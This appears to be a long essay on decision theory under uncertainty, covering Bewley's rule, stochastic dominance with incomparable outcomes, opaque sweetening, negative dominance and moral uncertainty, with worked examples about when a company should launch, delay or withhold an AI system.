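The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that handles forecasts in the way the multi-utility theorem handles values. It ranks option f above option g only if f has the higher expected utility on every forecast μ in a set C:

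Σ μ(s)u(f(s)) > Σ μ(s)u(g(s)) for every μ in C

Here s is a state of the world, and f(s) is the outcome of f in that state. Bewley treated g as the status quo, which a person gives up only for an option that is better on every forecast.

Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups had been estimating the risk from a launch. The worried experts' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% would give chances of success of 0.8 and 0.9988. Anyone who values the status quo at a, where a is below 0.8, would prefer launching on either forecast. Yampolskiy's and LeCun's figures would give chances from 0.01 to almost 1, which would leave the options unranked for nearly any value of a (own calculation). Whether the forecasts fall on both sides of a matters more than how far apart they are.

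If a also varies, the gamble ranks higher only when the lowest forecast of success is above the highest a. With a between 0.6 and 0.9, the launch is unranked because the experts' lowest forecast, 0.8, is below 0.9. The experts would agree to launch if the worried group lowered its risk estimate below 10% (own calculation).

A group with many forecasts and many utility functions must decide whether to consider every pairing of the two or only the pairs its members hold. Suppose Ann puts the chance of success at 0.9 and values the status quo at 0.8, while Ben puts the chance at 0.6 and values the status quo at 0.5. Both want to launch, but a person with Ann's values and Ben's forecast would refuse, since 0.6 is below 0.8. Considering every pairing would therefore override their agreement to launch, while considering only their own pairs would accept an agreement that Ann would abandon if she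 came to share Ben's forecast (own calculation).

I think the group should consider every combination when the members can still learn from one another, because one of them must be wrong about the odds.

A disagreement cannot always be divided into forecasts and values in this way. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) dropped the completeness axiom from a standard theory of choice in which probabilities are not given. Preferences are then represented by a set of functions, and in some of these the utility of an outcome can depend on the state it occurs in. Nau proves only that at least one function in the set must separate into a forecast and a utility function.

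A stricter rule than Bewley's compares one option's worst forecast with the other's best. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, define it as ranking f above g when

min over μ in C of Σ μ(s)u(f(s)) > max over μ in D of Σ μ(s)u(g(s))

The sets C and D may be the same, or they may differ, for instance if doctors want to hold a new treatment to a higher standard than an existing one. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a rule of this kind in 1983. When C and D are the same, the rule gives each option a range of expected utilities and ranks one option above another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Decision theorists call such a ranking an interval order.

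The stricter rule gives the same answer as Bewley's, with the same set of forecasts, when one option has a certain value, like the status quo in the gamble. The rules differ when the same unknown affects both options. Suppose the risk x of launching now is between 5% and 50%, and a delay would cut it by a fifth, whatever it is, at a cost of 0.005 on the scale from catastrophe to success. The delay is then better by

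0.2x − 0.005

which is positive whenever x is above 2.5%. Bewley's rule therefore ranks delay above launching now. But the delay's worst expected utility is 0.595 and the best for launching now is 0.95, so the stricter rule leaves them unranked (own calculation).

Echenique and colleagues offer the stricter rule mainly to describe people who know the range of results an option could have but cannot trace how each result depends on the state of the world. They cite auction and voting experiments in which people failed to choose an option that was better whatever happened. They also prove that their rule can fail to rank such an option higher unless it reduces to ordinary expected utility. I think a company or government gives up too much by accepting that failure when it can see that the same risk affects both options. The stricter rule is easier to defend when separate teams forecast each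 option by different methods and nobody knows how their errors are related.

### Severely imprecise forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effects over the very long run may be too imprecise to rank any strategy above another. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people have impartial grounds to prefer one action to another only if they have some expectation that an ideal reasoner would find its total consequences better. If they understand the consequences too coarsely to form that expectation, they have no such grounds. DiGiovanni thinks this is true of any two actions, largely because many of the possible consequences have not occurred to anyone. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide people's choices.

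One critic replied that people can use dominance when they cannot calculate expected values. For example, someone whose estimate of existential risk ranges from 0.2% to 10% could still be confident that working to prevent a catastrophe gives a better distribution of outcomes. Another commenter doubted that this changes the conclusion, because when forecasts are severely imprecise, dominance seems at least as hard to establish as a difference in expected value.

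The commenter is right as long as the expected values exist. An option that first-order dominates on every forecast also has at least as high an expected utility on every forecast, under any increasing utility function. The converse is false. In another of the critic's examples, an action has an unknown probability p of improving things by P, and a smaller probability q of making them worse by a smaller amount Q. Its expected gain, pP − qQ, is positive on every such forecast, but the action does not first-order dominate doing nothing because it might do harm (own calculation). Dominance can still help when expected values do not exist, such as when they involve infinite sums, which the critic also mentions.

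DiGiovanni accepts that people can sometimes compare options with imprecise expected values, but denies that they can do so for consequences on this scale. The disagreement is therefore about whether one action is better on every reasonable forecast. If preventive work cuts the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is, the range falls from 0.2–10% to 0.18–9%. The work is then better on every forecast, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely. If the work raises the risk even slightly on some reasonable forecast, perhaps by speeding up a race between AI developers, neither dominance nor expected value can rank it above doing nothing (own calculation). People would then need evidence about whether the work backfires, which a more precise estimate of the overall risk would not provide.

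## Does dominance still hold when outcomes cannot be compared?

First-order dominance requires a ranking of outcomes, and the tests so far have assumed that the ranking is complete. People who care about both liberty and prosperity may not have a complete ranking. For example, they might rank a free and rich future first and extinction last, but be unable to rank a free but poor future against an unfree but rich one.

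The usual test compares, for each outcome, the options' chances of producing something at least as good. One example is the choice between an all-or-nothing plan, which has an even chance of the best future or extinction, and a middling plan, which has an even chance of each of the two middle futures.

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | All-or-nothing plan | Middling plan |
|---|---|---|
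| Free and rich | 50% | 0% |
| Free but poor | 50% | 50% |
| Unfree but rich | 50% | 50% |
| Extinction | 100% | 100% |

By this test, the all-or-nothing plan dominates, because it is ahead in the first row and level in the others (own calculation). That result cannot be right, because the plan has a 50% chance of extinction and the middling plan has none. Anyone who thinks the middle futures are nearly as good as the best one should therefore reject the all-or-nothing plan.

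### Repairing the definition

Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* illustrates the same fault with the example of a writer choosing between two coffee shops. The first has good coffee and a calm room but is closed a third of the time. The second is always open and is equally likely to offer both, only the coffee, or only the calm. If a wasted day would be bad enough, the writer should go to the second, but the first dominates by the usual test.

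The test goes wrong because it treats every standard of "good enough" as a single outcome. A person might be satisfied with either of the middle futures, and no single outcome marks that standard. Russell therefore replaces outcomes with sets of outcomes. A set is upward-closed if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains everything at least as good. F then dominates G when

P_F(U) ≥ P_G(U) for every upward-closed set U, and P_F(U) > P_G(U) for at least one.

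In the example, the first three rows of the table cover three of these sets, and the remaining set contains every future except extinction. The all-or-nothing plan has a 50% chance of producing a future in that set and the middling plan has a 100% chance, so the all-or-nothing plan no longer dominates. The middling plan doesn't dominate either, because it has no chance of producing the best future. When people can rank every outcome on a finite list, each upward-closed set contains the outcomes at a given level or better, so the repaired test is the same as the old one.

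The link with utility functions also holds when some outcomes cannot be compared. Any utility function that respects the partial ranking is a sum of steps, each of which adds utility to every outcome in some upward-closed set. An option therefore passes the repaired test exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every such function. If extinction has utility 0 and the best future has utility 1, the all-or-nothing plan has an expected utility of 0.5, and the middling plan's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the two middle futures. People disagree about which plan is better if some put that average above 0.5 and others put it below (own calculation).

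The repaired test can still rank safety measures. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, 30% to a free but poor future, 40% to an unfree but rich one, and 20% to one that is both free and rich. If security audits shifted two percentage points from extinction to the free but poor future, launching with them would dominate launching without them. A cap on computing power might cut the extinction risk further, to 5%. But if slower growth also lowered the chance of a rich future from 60% to 59%, the cap would not dominate, because someone who thought poverty almost as bad as extinction could object to it (own calculation).

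Even the repaired test has exceptions. Russell imagines a person who cares infinitely more about love than money, and whose amount of love is a random number between 0 and 1 whatever they do. Each upward-closed set is equally likely whether or not they pick up a $100 bill, so by this test leaving the money is no worse than taking it. Russell's final definition avoids this by requiring some way to pair the outcomes of F with those of G, matching equal shares of probability, so that F's outcome is at least as good in every pair. This is the method used earlier with the 100 tickets for staged release. The two definitions agree whenever the set of outcomes is finite or countable, as it is for all the lotteries here.

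### Opaque sweetening

A second problem arises even with the correct definition. Let A be the free but poor future and B the unfree but rich one, and let A+ and B+ be the same futures with one more disease cured. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes a person who prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between either version of A and either version of B. That person must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

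| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Improved gamble | B+ | A+ |

The improved gamble dominates, since it offers the same chance of each kind of future with an extra cure. But if the coin lands heads, it gives B+ where the original gives A, and if the coin lands tails, it gives A+ where the original gives B. Either way, this person would not prefer the improved gamble's outcome. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the chooser cannot see which of the two sweetened outcomes they will get.

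Some philosophers conclude that the person may decline to prefer the improved gamble. Miriam Schoenfield defended this view in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Ryan Doody has since taken a similar position. They rely on versions of a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call statewise maximality, which is that a person can reasonably not prefer one option to another if there is no state in which the person prefers its outcome.

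The main argument for the principle appeals to what people would think if they knew more. A review of Hare's later book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a rescuer who can save one person in three hours or a different person in two and a half. If the rescuer would have no preference after learning who was where, it seems reasonable to have none before. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, quotes a further objection from Schoenfield, that the opposite view would require people to pick one option even when they know it will not get them anything better. Schoenfield thinks people who insist on the improved gamble fetishize expected value.

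Ralf Bader argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that dominance should govern the choice even when outcomes cannot be compared. He answered the charge of fetishism by saying that dominance alone favours the improved gamble, without any calculation of expected value, and Lederman accepts this answer.

### The case against statewise maximality

Francis and Gustafsson first question whether people may always adopt the attitude they know they will have later. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. They know that once they see how the coin lands, they will wish they had made one of the bets, but it may still be irrational to bet now.

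Another defence of statewise maximality is that only final outcomes matter, so a state should not affect the choice if neither outcome in it is preferred. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this reasoning also supports a stricter rule, under which a person must prefer an option that is better in some state and worse in none. The stricter rule leads to a cycle of preferences with three equally likely states.

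| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2, because A+ is better than A in state 1 and the other two states do not affect the comparison. Likewise, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 because of state 2, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 because of state 3. Yet all three offer the same chances of A+, A and B.

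Doody avoids the cycle by claiming only that a person may choose the option the stricter rule favours, not that they must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson think Doody's reasons for permitting the choice are also reasons for requiring the preference. Even if they are right, the cycle refutes only the stricter rule, so they also argue directly against statewise maximality.

A person is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if, when one comes with heads and the other with tails, they don't mind which comes with heads. Anyone who thinks only probabilities matter should be coin-flip indifferent between A and extinction, since they can easily compare the two, and likewise between B and extinction. The argument shows that they must then be coin-flip indifferent between A and B. Francis and Gustafsson use an apple, an orange and poison, but the argument works equally well with these futures.

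| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A | B | Extinction |
| Second gamble | Extinction | B | A |
| Third gamble | B | Extinction | A |
| Fourth gamble | B | A | Extinction |

The argument uses the sure-thing principle, which lets people ignore any state in which two options have the same outcome. The first and second gambles both give B in state 2 and otherwise only swap A with extinction, so the person is indifferent between them. The second and third gambles only swap B with extinction, and the third and fourth only swap A with extinction, so the person is also indifferent between the gambles in each of these pairs. By transitivity, the first and fourth gambles are equally good. Both give extinction in state 3, so the person can ignore that state, and getting A in state 1 and B in state 2 must be as good as getting B in state 1 and A in state 2.

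The plain gamble is as good as its reverse, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The improved gamble is better than that reverse whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is also better than the plain gamble.

Critics may say that assuming coin-flip indifference between A and extinction comes close to assuming dominance. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the assumption covers only outcomes people can compare, and nobody in this debate had questioned dominance for those. A defender of statewise maximality can still reject the sure-thing principle, but Lederman shows that some difficulties would remain.

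Lederman imagines Mira, who collects matchsticks and marbles. She values each extra matchstick the same, and each extra marble the same, and is neutral about risk, but she cannot always rank a gain in one against a loss in the other. In one gamble, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of zero. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. Mira should prefer the second gamble. But she may be unable to rank losing four matchsticks against losing two marbles, or winning four matchsticks against winning four marbles, and statewise maximality would then allow her to take the first gamble.

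Deferentialism, a theory that Hare set out and then rejected, goes further. It allows Mira to turn down a coin toss that would win her 100 matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails, because it can use a different utility function in each state. Few people would accept this result, and the problems with statewise maximality now seem worse than the oddity of choosing the improved gamble.

The case is even clearer for a committee. Suppose one member ranks both versions of A above both versions of B, and another does the opposite. They disagree about whether A is better than B+ and whether B is better than A+. Yet both prefer the improved gamble, because by each member's ranking it offers the same chances of better results (own calculation). A committee that used statewise maximality to justify keeping the plain gamble would be acting against the preferences of all its members.

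### Negative dominance

Negative dominance is a weaker principle that dominance does not contradict. It holds that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, regardless of the states in which they occur. In opaque sweetening, it gives no reason to deny that the improved gamble is better, because A+ is better than A. When people can rank all outcomes, hardly anyone would dispute the principle, since it then means only that a lottery cannot be better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

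Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that the principle conflicts with independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose Mira has no preference between what she has and either of two trades: giving two marbles for four matchsticks, or giving two matchsticks for four marbles. The table follows the proof, and each result shows the change in matchsticks, then the change in marbles. The results within each gamble are equally likely.

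| Step | Gamble | Compared with what she has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+4, 0) or (−4, 0) | Equal |
| 2 | (0, +4) or (0, −4) | Equal |
| 3 | (+4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, +4) or (0, −4) | Equal |
| 4 | (+4, 0), (−4, +4), (0, +4) or (+4, −4) | Better |
| 5 | (−2, +4) or (+4, −2) | Better |

The first two gambles involve only one kind of object and average zero, so Mira is indifferent between each of them and what she has. Independence lets us combine them into the third. The fourth improves on the third by adding four marbles to one of the bad results and four matchsticks to the other. We get the fifth by grouping the fourth gamble's results in pairs. An even chance of (−4, +4) or (0, +4) varies only in matchsticks, so it is as good as its average, (−2, +4). In the same way, an even chance of (+4, 0) or (+4, −4) is as good as (+4, −2). The fifth gamble is therefore better than what Mira has, although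 she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has, which contradicts negative dominance.

The conflict doesn't depend on Mira's unusual precision. Lederman proves versions of it for people who value each extra unit less than the last or who dislike risk. The conflict also remains when people can rank many trades between the two goods, as long as at least one suitable trade in each direction is unranked against the status quo.

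Lederman finds it hard to accept that Mira must take the final gamble. Mira may keep what she has or accept either trade. If someone then replaces the two trades with a coin toss between them, she has to choose the toss, even though she neither enjoys gambling nor dislikes making decisions.

Francis and Gustafsson give an example that counts against negative dominance. A job offers a choice of two packages. The plain package is $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The mystery package has an even chance of being $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five. Someone who values money and holidays linearly might have no preference between the plain package and either possible outcome of the mystery package. But the mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts, so they should surely take the plain one. Negative dominance implies that the plain package is not better,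 because they don't prefer it to either outcome.

That is hard to believe, given the numbers. Anyone who values a day's holiday at less than $3,000 prefers the plain package to the one with 55 days, and anyone who values it at more than about $1,333 prefers the plain package to the one with five. So the plain package beats at least one of the possible results at any value, and it beats the gamble by $10,000 and five days on average (own calculation). A person who cannot settle on a value does not know which result the plain package beats, but still has no reason to doubt that it is better than the gamble.

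Francis and Gustafsson think negative dominance fetishizes overall rankings, making people care about them beyond the considerations that support them. Lederman has a similar worry about independence, that it makes people care about features of a gamble as a whole, beyond its prizes, and would like an explanation of why they should. One possible explanation is that there is always a fact about which outcome is better, but it is sometimes indeterminate. It could then be definite that one gamble is better than another without being definite which of its prizes is better. People who think values are truly incomparable cannot use this explanation.

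One can keep negative dominance by giving up independence. Lederman constructs a theory in which first-order dominance still holds and a gamble is worth its average value whenever people can rank all its prizes against one another. But this means giving up the multi-utility theorem and finding a reason for even risk-neutral people to violate independence. The usual reason is risk aversion, and Mira is not risk-averse. Lederman remains undecided.

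### Two people and one coin

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) derives a similar conflict without assuming independence. Suppose an artist's life, a, and a banker's life, b, are incomparable, and a+ is an artist's life slightly better than a. Two lotteries assign lives to two people.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | a | b |
| Lottery 1, second person | b | a |
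| Lottery 2, first person | a+ | b |
| Lottery 2, second person | a | b |

Under both lotteries, each person has an even chance of each career. The second person's chances are the same in both, and the first person's are better in lottery 2. By the paper's principle of personal good, if everyone has the same chance of existing under both lotteries, and one lottery is at least as good for each person by first-order dominance and better for someone, then it is better overall. The principle therefore ranks lottery 2 higher.

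Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. If the two careers are incomparable, a world with one of each seems incomparable with a world with two of either, even if one artist's life is slightly improved. No outcome of lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of lottery 1, so by negative dominance lottery 2 is not better than lottery 1.

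Tarsney and colleagues extend the result by replacing the two people with two groups. It then applies to people who cannot rank total welfare against equality, or a larger population against a smaller one. They first present the extended result as an argument that such incomparability does not exist.

Someone who believes that some outcomes cannot be compared must reject personal good or negative dominance. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject personal good, since they may prefer that two people share the same fate even if separate fates would give each a slightly better chance. But that reason has little to do with incomparability, so the paper treats rejecting negative dominance as the more natural choice. Negative dominance could be replaced with the weaker condition that, however the incomparable outcomes are ranked, some outcome of the better lottery must be better than some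 outcome of the other. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, two artists, one with the improved life, are better than one artist and one banker; if the banker's life is better, two bankers are better than one of each. The plain job package also passes this test.

Giving up negative dominance also means giving up statewise maximality, which is stronger. But personal good has problems too. With no limit on the number of people or outcomes, Tarsney and colleagues construct two lotteries. Each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a good life under the first and a one-third chance under the second, yet total welfare is certain to be negative under the first and positive under the second. Personal good therefore conflicts with negative dominance in such cases, even when all outcomes are comparable.

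The paper's last theorem affects people who rank all outcomes but leave their attitude to risk open. It adds first-order dominance, transitivity, and the assumption that any large enough group of people could form a world as good as any given one. Suppose one lottery has an even chance of total welfare of 10 or 2, and another gives 5 for certain. In each lottery, we can replace the people in each state with different people whose world is equally good, then move both populations into one state and leave the other empty. Nobody's own chances change, so by personal good each lottery is as good as before. The first lottery now gives an even chance of 12 and the second an even chance of 10, so by first-order dominance total utilitarians must prefer the first (own calculation).

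The same steps would make total utilitarians rank all such lotteries by their average. Dominance seemed useful earlier because people with the same moral theory could differ about risk. Total utilitarians who accept these premises cannot differ in this way. Those who want to be cautious about total welfare have to reject one of the premises, most plausibly personal good.

### Which choices about AI would change

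The repaired definition removes the dangerous recommendation to gamble on the best future or extinction rather than accept one of two imperfect futures. The other disputes affect less dramatic choices. Suppose liberty and prosperity each have an agreed scale from 0 to 10, and a cautious AI policy is certain to give 6 on both. A race between developers has a 50% chance of giving 9 for liberty and 1 for prosperity, and a 50% chance of the reverse. The race averages 5 on both scales, so everyone who weighs them linearly prefers the cautious policy, whatever weights they use. But people who care mostly about one of the two values would prefer the race outcome that scores 9 on it to the cautious policy (own calculation).

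| Principles kept | Improved or plain gamble | Cautious policy or race |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance and independence | Improved gamble | Cautious policy |
| Dominance and negative dominance | Improved gamble | Unranked |
| Statewise maximality | Either is reasonable | Either is reasonable |

The right-hand column is for a person who has not settled how to weigh liberty against prosperity. Even the repaired dominance test does not rank the cautious policy above the race, because the race has a higher chance of a liberty score of 9. Ranking the cautious policy higher also requires the linear scales and independence. Someone who keeps negative dominance can therefore still use every ranking from first-order dominance, and loses only some of the rankings that come from agreement among utility functions.

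A board whose members each have settled weights does not face this choice. If the members all follow expected utility theory with linear scales, they agree on the cautious policy even though they disagree about each outcome of the race. Applying negative dominance to the board's ranking would require ignoring that agreement.

Negative dominance also has little force once extinction is possible. If the cautious policy and the race each carried a 1% risk of extinction, everyone would rank the cautious policy's outcome of 6 on both scales above extinction, which would be one of the race's possible outcomes. Negative dominance would then no longer prevent anyone from preferring the cautious policy (own calculation). Its defenders could ask people to set aside the shared 1% before comparing the options, but independence would normally justify that step, and they have given it up.

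## Dominance when it is uncertain which moral theory is right

A company may know exactly what its AI system will do and still be unsure whether releasing it would be wrong. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct rather than about facts. Dominance can help in two ways, which need different assumptions.

The simpler way is to look for agreement across theories. If every theory a person gives some credence (degree of belief) ranks A at least as high as B, and at least one ranks A higher, the person should choose A. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She is inclined to think that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case the dishes are equally good. But she finds it plausible that animal welfare matters, in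 which case the risotto is better, so she should order it. This is statewise dominance with moral theories in place of states of the world. Jane doesn't have to decide how bad the foie gras would be if animals matter, or compare one theory with another.

The more ambitious approach applies stochastic dominance to choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a moral theory, or all of a person's reasons together, favour an option. This requires ranking the verdicts of every theory on one scale.

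Suppose a company has trained a medical AI system on patients' records without their permission. A theory that judges acts by their results ranks releasing the system above withholding it, because release would save lives. A theory based on rights ranks withholding it higher. The managers give each theory a credence of 50%, so they cannot rely on the theories agreeing. But suppose they can place the four verdicts, one from each theory on each option, on a single scale from 1 (least choiceworthy) to 4 (most choiceworthy).

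| | Results matter most (50%) | Rights matter most (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | 1 |
| Withhold | 2 | 4 |

Withholding is equally likely to be at level 2 or level 4, and release is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 3, so withholding dominates release (own calculation).

The answer depends on how the managers match the levels. If they think that letting patients die is worse than violating rights, and that saving lives is better than respecting rights, withholding moves to levels 1 and 3 and release to levels 2 and 4. Release then dominates, although each theory still ranks the options as before. If both results-based verdicts rank above both rights-based ones, neither option dominates. The two rankings can be combined without ties in six ways. Withholding dominates in one, release in another, and neither in the remaining four. For an option to dominate, the top and bottom levels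 must both come from the theory that favours it, and that theory must have a credence of at least 50% (own calculation).

### A promise or a game

Absolutists believe that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, uses stochastic dominance to help them decide what to do when an act might be of a forbidden kind. If they refuse every such risk, they can do almost nothing, but if they accept any act that has some chance of being permissible, their rules hardly matter. Many therefore propose that an act is wrong if its probability of breaking a rule exceeds some threshold. Critics reply that any threshold is arbitrary, and ask why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be permitted but a 28% chance forbidden.

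Tarsney imagines having tickets to a big game and vaguely remembering a promise to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon, with no way to contact her. In another version, Tarsney certainly agreed to help, but did so in hospital on a strong painkiller, and doesn't know whether such a promise is binding. The first case involves uncertainty about a fact and the second uncertainty about morality, but the calculation is the same.

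For an absolutist, keeping a binding promise is more choiceworthy than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is less choiceworthy than any amount of boredom. Tarsney represents keeping the promise as +∞ and breaking it as −∞. If there is no binding promise, the game is worth +20 and painting +5.

| | Binding promise (50%) | No binding promise (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Help paint | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

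The next table gives each option's chance of reaching at least a given level.

| | −∞ | +5 | +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help paint | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Go to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Helping is more likely to reach +5 and +∞ and equally likely to reach every other value, so it dominates. If the chance of a binding promise is p, helping reaches +20 with probability p and the game reaches it with probability 1 − p. Helping therefore dominates exactly when p is at least 0.5. At 0.49, the game has a 51% chance of reaching +20 and helping has a 49% chance, so neither dominates.

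The threshold is lower if Tarsney's team might lose. If the chance of a loss is one in three, and a loss would make the game worth −10, then the game is worth +20 only if there is no binding promise and the team wins, which has a probability of (1 − p) × 2/3. Helping dominates when p is at least as high as this probability, so the threshold is 0.4. More generally, if the team's chance of winning is w, the threshold is w/(1 + w), which is about 9% when w is 10% (own calculation).

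This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the threshold follows from the order of the outcomes and the chance of a good game. It also avoids what Tarsney calls "Pascalian paralysis". Any chance of −∞ lowers an option's expected value to −∞, so a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a promise would count the same as certainty. If every option might fulfil one duty and violate another, every expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Stochastic dominance avoids these sums because it uses only the order of the levels. Replacing the infinities with +9001 and −9001 does not change the result, so the argument also works for people who think duties have great but finite weight.

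But the argument has to assume both that a fulfilled duty is at the top of the scale and that a violated one is at the bottom. If keeping the promise were worth only +5, like any other afternoon of painting, helping could never reach +20 and would dominate only if the promise were certainly binding (own calculation). Giving special value to keeping a demanding promise seems natural, but it seems less natural for obeying a rule against killing, which most people do every day without effort. Tarsney notes that either assumption can be enough alone given suitable background uncertainty, which the next section explains.

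### A deployment that might break an absolute rule

A developer might face the same choice (illustration and own calculation). Suppose its managers accept an absolute rule against exposing people to deadly risks without their consent, but are unsure whether agreeing to a system's terms of use counts as consent. They think there is a 40% chance that deployment would break the rule. If it would not, they think the system has a 60% chance of bringing a large benefit and a 40% chance of doing some harm.

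| | Rule forbids deployment (40%) | Allowed, large benefit (36%) | Allowed, some harm (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Duty fulfilled | Little change | Little change |
| Deploy | Duty violated | Large benefit | Some harm |

Withholding has a 40% chance of an outcome at least as good as a large benefit, because fulfilling an absolute duty ranks above a large benefit. Deployment has a 36% chance. Withholding is also more likely to reach every other level above the lowest, so it dominates. The threshold for dominance is a 37.5% chance (0.6/1.6) that withholding fulfills an absolute duty. If the managers were certain that a permitted deployment would bring a large benefit, the threshold would be 50% and withholding would no longer dominate.

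They might also suspect that they have an absolute duty to deploy, perhaps because they have promised the system to patients who need it. If there is a 20% chance that this duty exists, and the two duties cannot both exist, the threshold for withholding rises from 37.5% to 42.5%.

In this example the managers are sure of an absolutist theory and unsure only about what it forbids. The argument is weaker for someone who is also unsure whether absolutism is true. A consequentialist might say that millions of preventable deaths are worse than any broken rule. If a person puts those deaths at the bottom of the scale, and only withholding would allow them, withholding cannot dominate, because it has the higher chance of the worst level. Putting duty at both ends of the scale assumes that the absolutist is right on this point.

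### Trivial rules, grave rules and combined acts

The threshold is the same for every rule, however serious. A 50% threshold may seem reasonable for white lies, but a judge should surely worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. Tarsney replies that someone below the threshold can still use consequentialist reasoning, with results no worse than those of the best consequentialist theory. Absolutists can also add stricter principles for serious rules, because avoiding dominated options is only a minimum requirement.

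These replies defend the minimum, but they don't solve the more important problem that, if the judge needs a lower threshold than the liar, dominance has not provided it. Tarsney concedes that considering both the probability and the seriousness of a violation leads towards weighing the two together, as expected-value theories do, and that this gives up much of what makes deontology distinctive.

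Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used an example of two skiers to raise another problem. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The person with the rifle believes that they ought to shoot a deliberate killer and must never shoot someone who is innocently unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has a 40% chance of being innocent, and shooting is acceptable if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 50%. Shooting either skier is then acceptable, but shooting both has a 64% chance of killing at least one innocent person (own calculation), which is above the threshold. It seems that one ought to shoot each skier but ought not to shoot both.

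Tarsney answers with a principle called Minimalism, under which people should assess each choice separately, and whether a combined act is right depends only on the choices that make it up. This fits with deontology more generally, since a deontologist would refuse to tell one lie even to avoid having to tell five later. If shooting each skier is right, shooting both is right, even with one bullet, because the marksman still makes two decisions about whom to shoot.

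The principle has a strange result if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither. This is now a single choice with a 64% risk, which is above the threshold, so shooting is wrong. The same shot would have been permissible if the marksman could also have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback, but argues that absolutists will have to accept something similar wherever they draw the line.

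To show why, Tarsney starts with an act that has a 1% risk of killing an innocent person and is certain to save ten others. If one person may do this, a thousand people may each do it in different places, although someone innocent will almost certainly die. Perhaps one person may then perform all thousand acts, first one at a time, then all at once, and then by pressing a single button. The next steps replace the thousand choices with one, link the risks so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and reveal the victims' names. The conclusion is that one may kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutists deny. Tarsney thinks their least bad option is to reject the step that replaces many choices with one.

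This matters for AI because a company decides how to package its releases. If each of 100 independent releases has a 1% chance of breaking an absolute rule, the chance that at least one does is about 63% (own calculation). With a 50% threshold, minimalism allows all 100 releases if the company could have made them separately, but forbids them if it has to release all or none. The people at risk could reasonably reject this distinction, since their danger is the same. A limit on the company's total risk would treat the two cases alike, but absolutists would then have to explain why earlier, unrelated releases can make a new one wrong.

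### Problems with relying on agreement

Looking for agreement among theories avoids the need for a common scale, but one of its problems concerns theories that leave some options unranked. Jacob Ross used a looser version of the principle, under which a person should choose A over B if some theory ranks A higher and none ranks B higher. William MacAskill showed in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that this version can produce cycles of preference. His example, applied here to a launch, has three options and three theories.

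| | Ranking | Cannot be compared with either |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Launch now above delay | Never launch |
| Theory 2 | Delay above never launching | Launch now |
| Theory 3 | Never launching above launching now | Delay |

Each ranking has one theory in favour and none against. A person who gives some credence to all three theories should therefore prefer launching now to delay, delay to never launching, and never launching to launching now.

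Requiring every other theory to rank the two options as equal prevents the cycle, but it also undermines the argument Ross wanted the principle for. Ross imagined someone who is 99% sure of nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else, and gives 1% credence to a theory that favours turning a runaway trolley to the left. Since nihilism gives no reason against turning left, Ross concluded that the person should turn left. But a nihilist in Ross's sense denies both that one option is better and that the two are equally good, so the stricter principle doesn't apply.

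*Rejecting Supererogationism* (Tarsney 2018) repairs the argument with a definition of equality from the philosopher John Broome. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other and both are better than the same things and worse than the same things. Under nihilism all options are equal in this sense, because nothing is better than anything. In the launch example, Theory 1 ranks launching now above delay but does not rank never launching above delay, so launching now and never launching are not equal. The repaired principle therefore produces no cycle and still allows Ross's argument.

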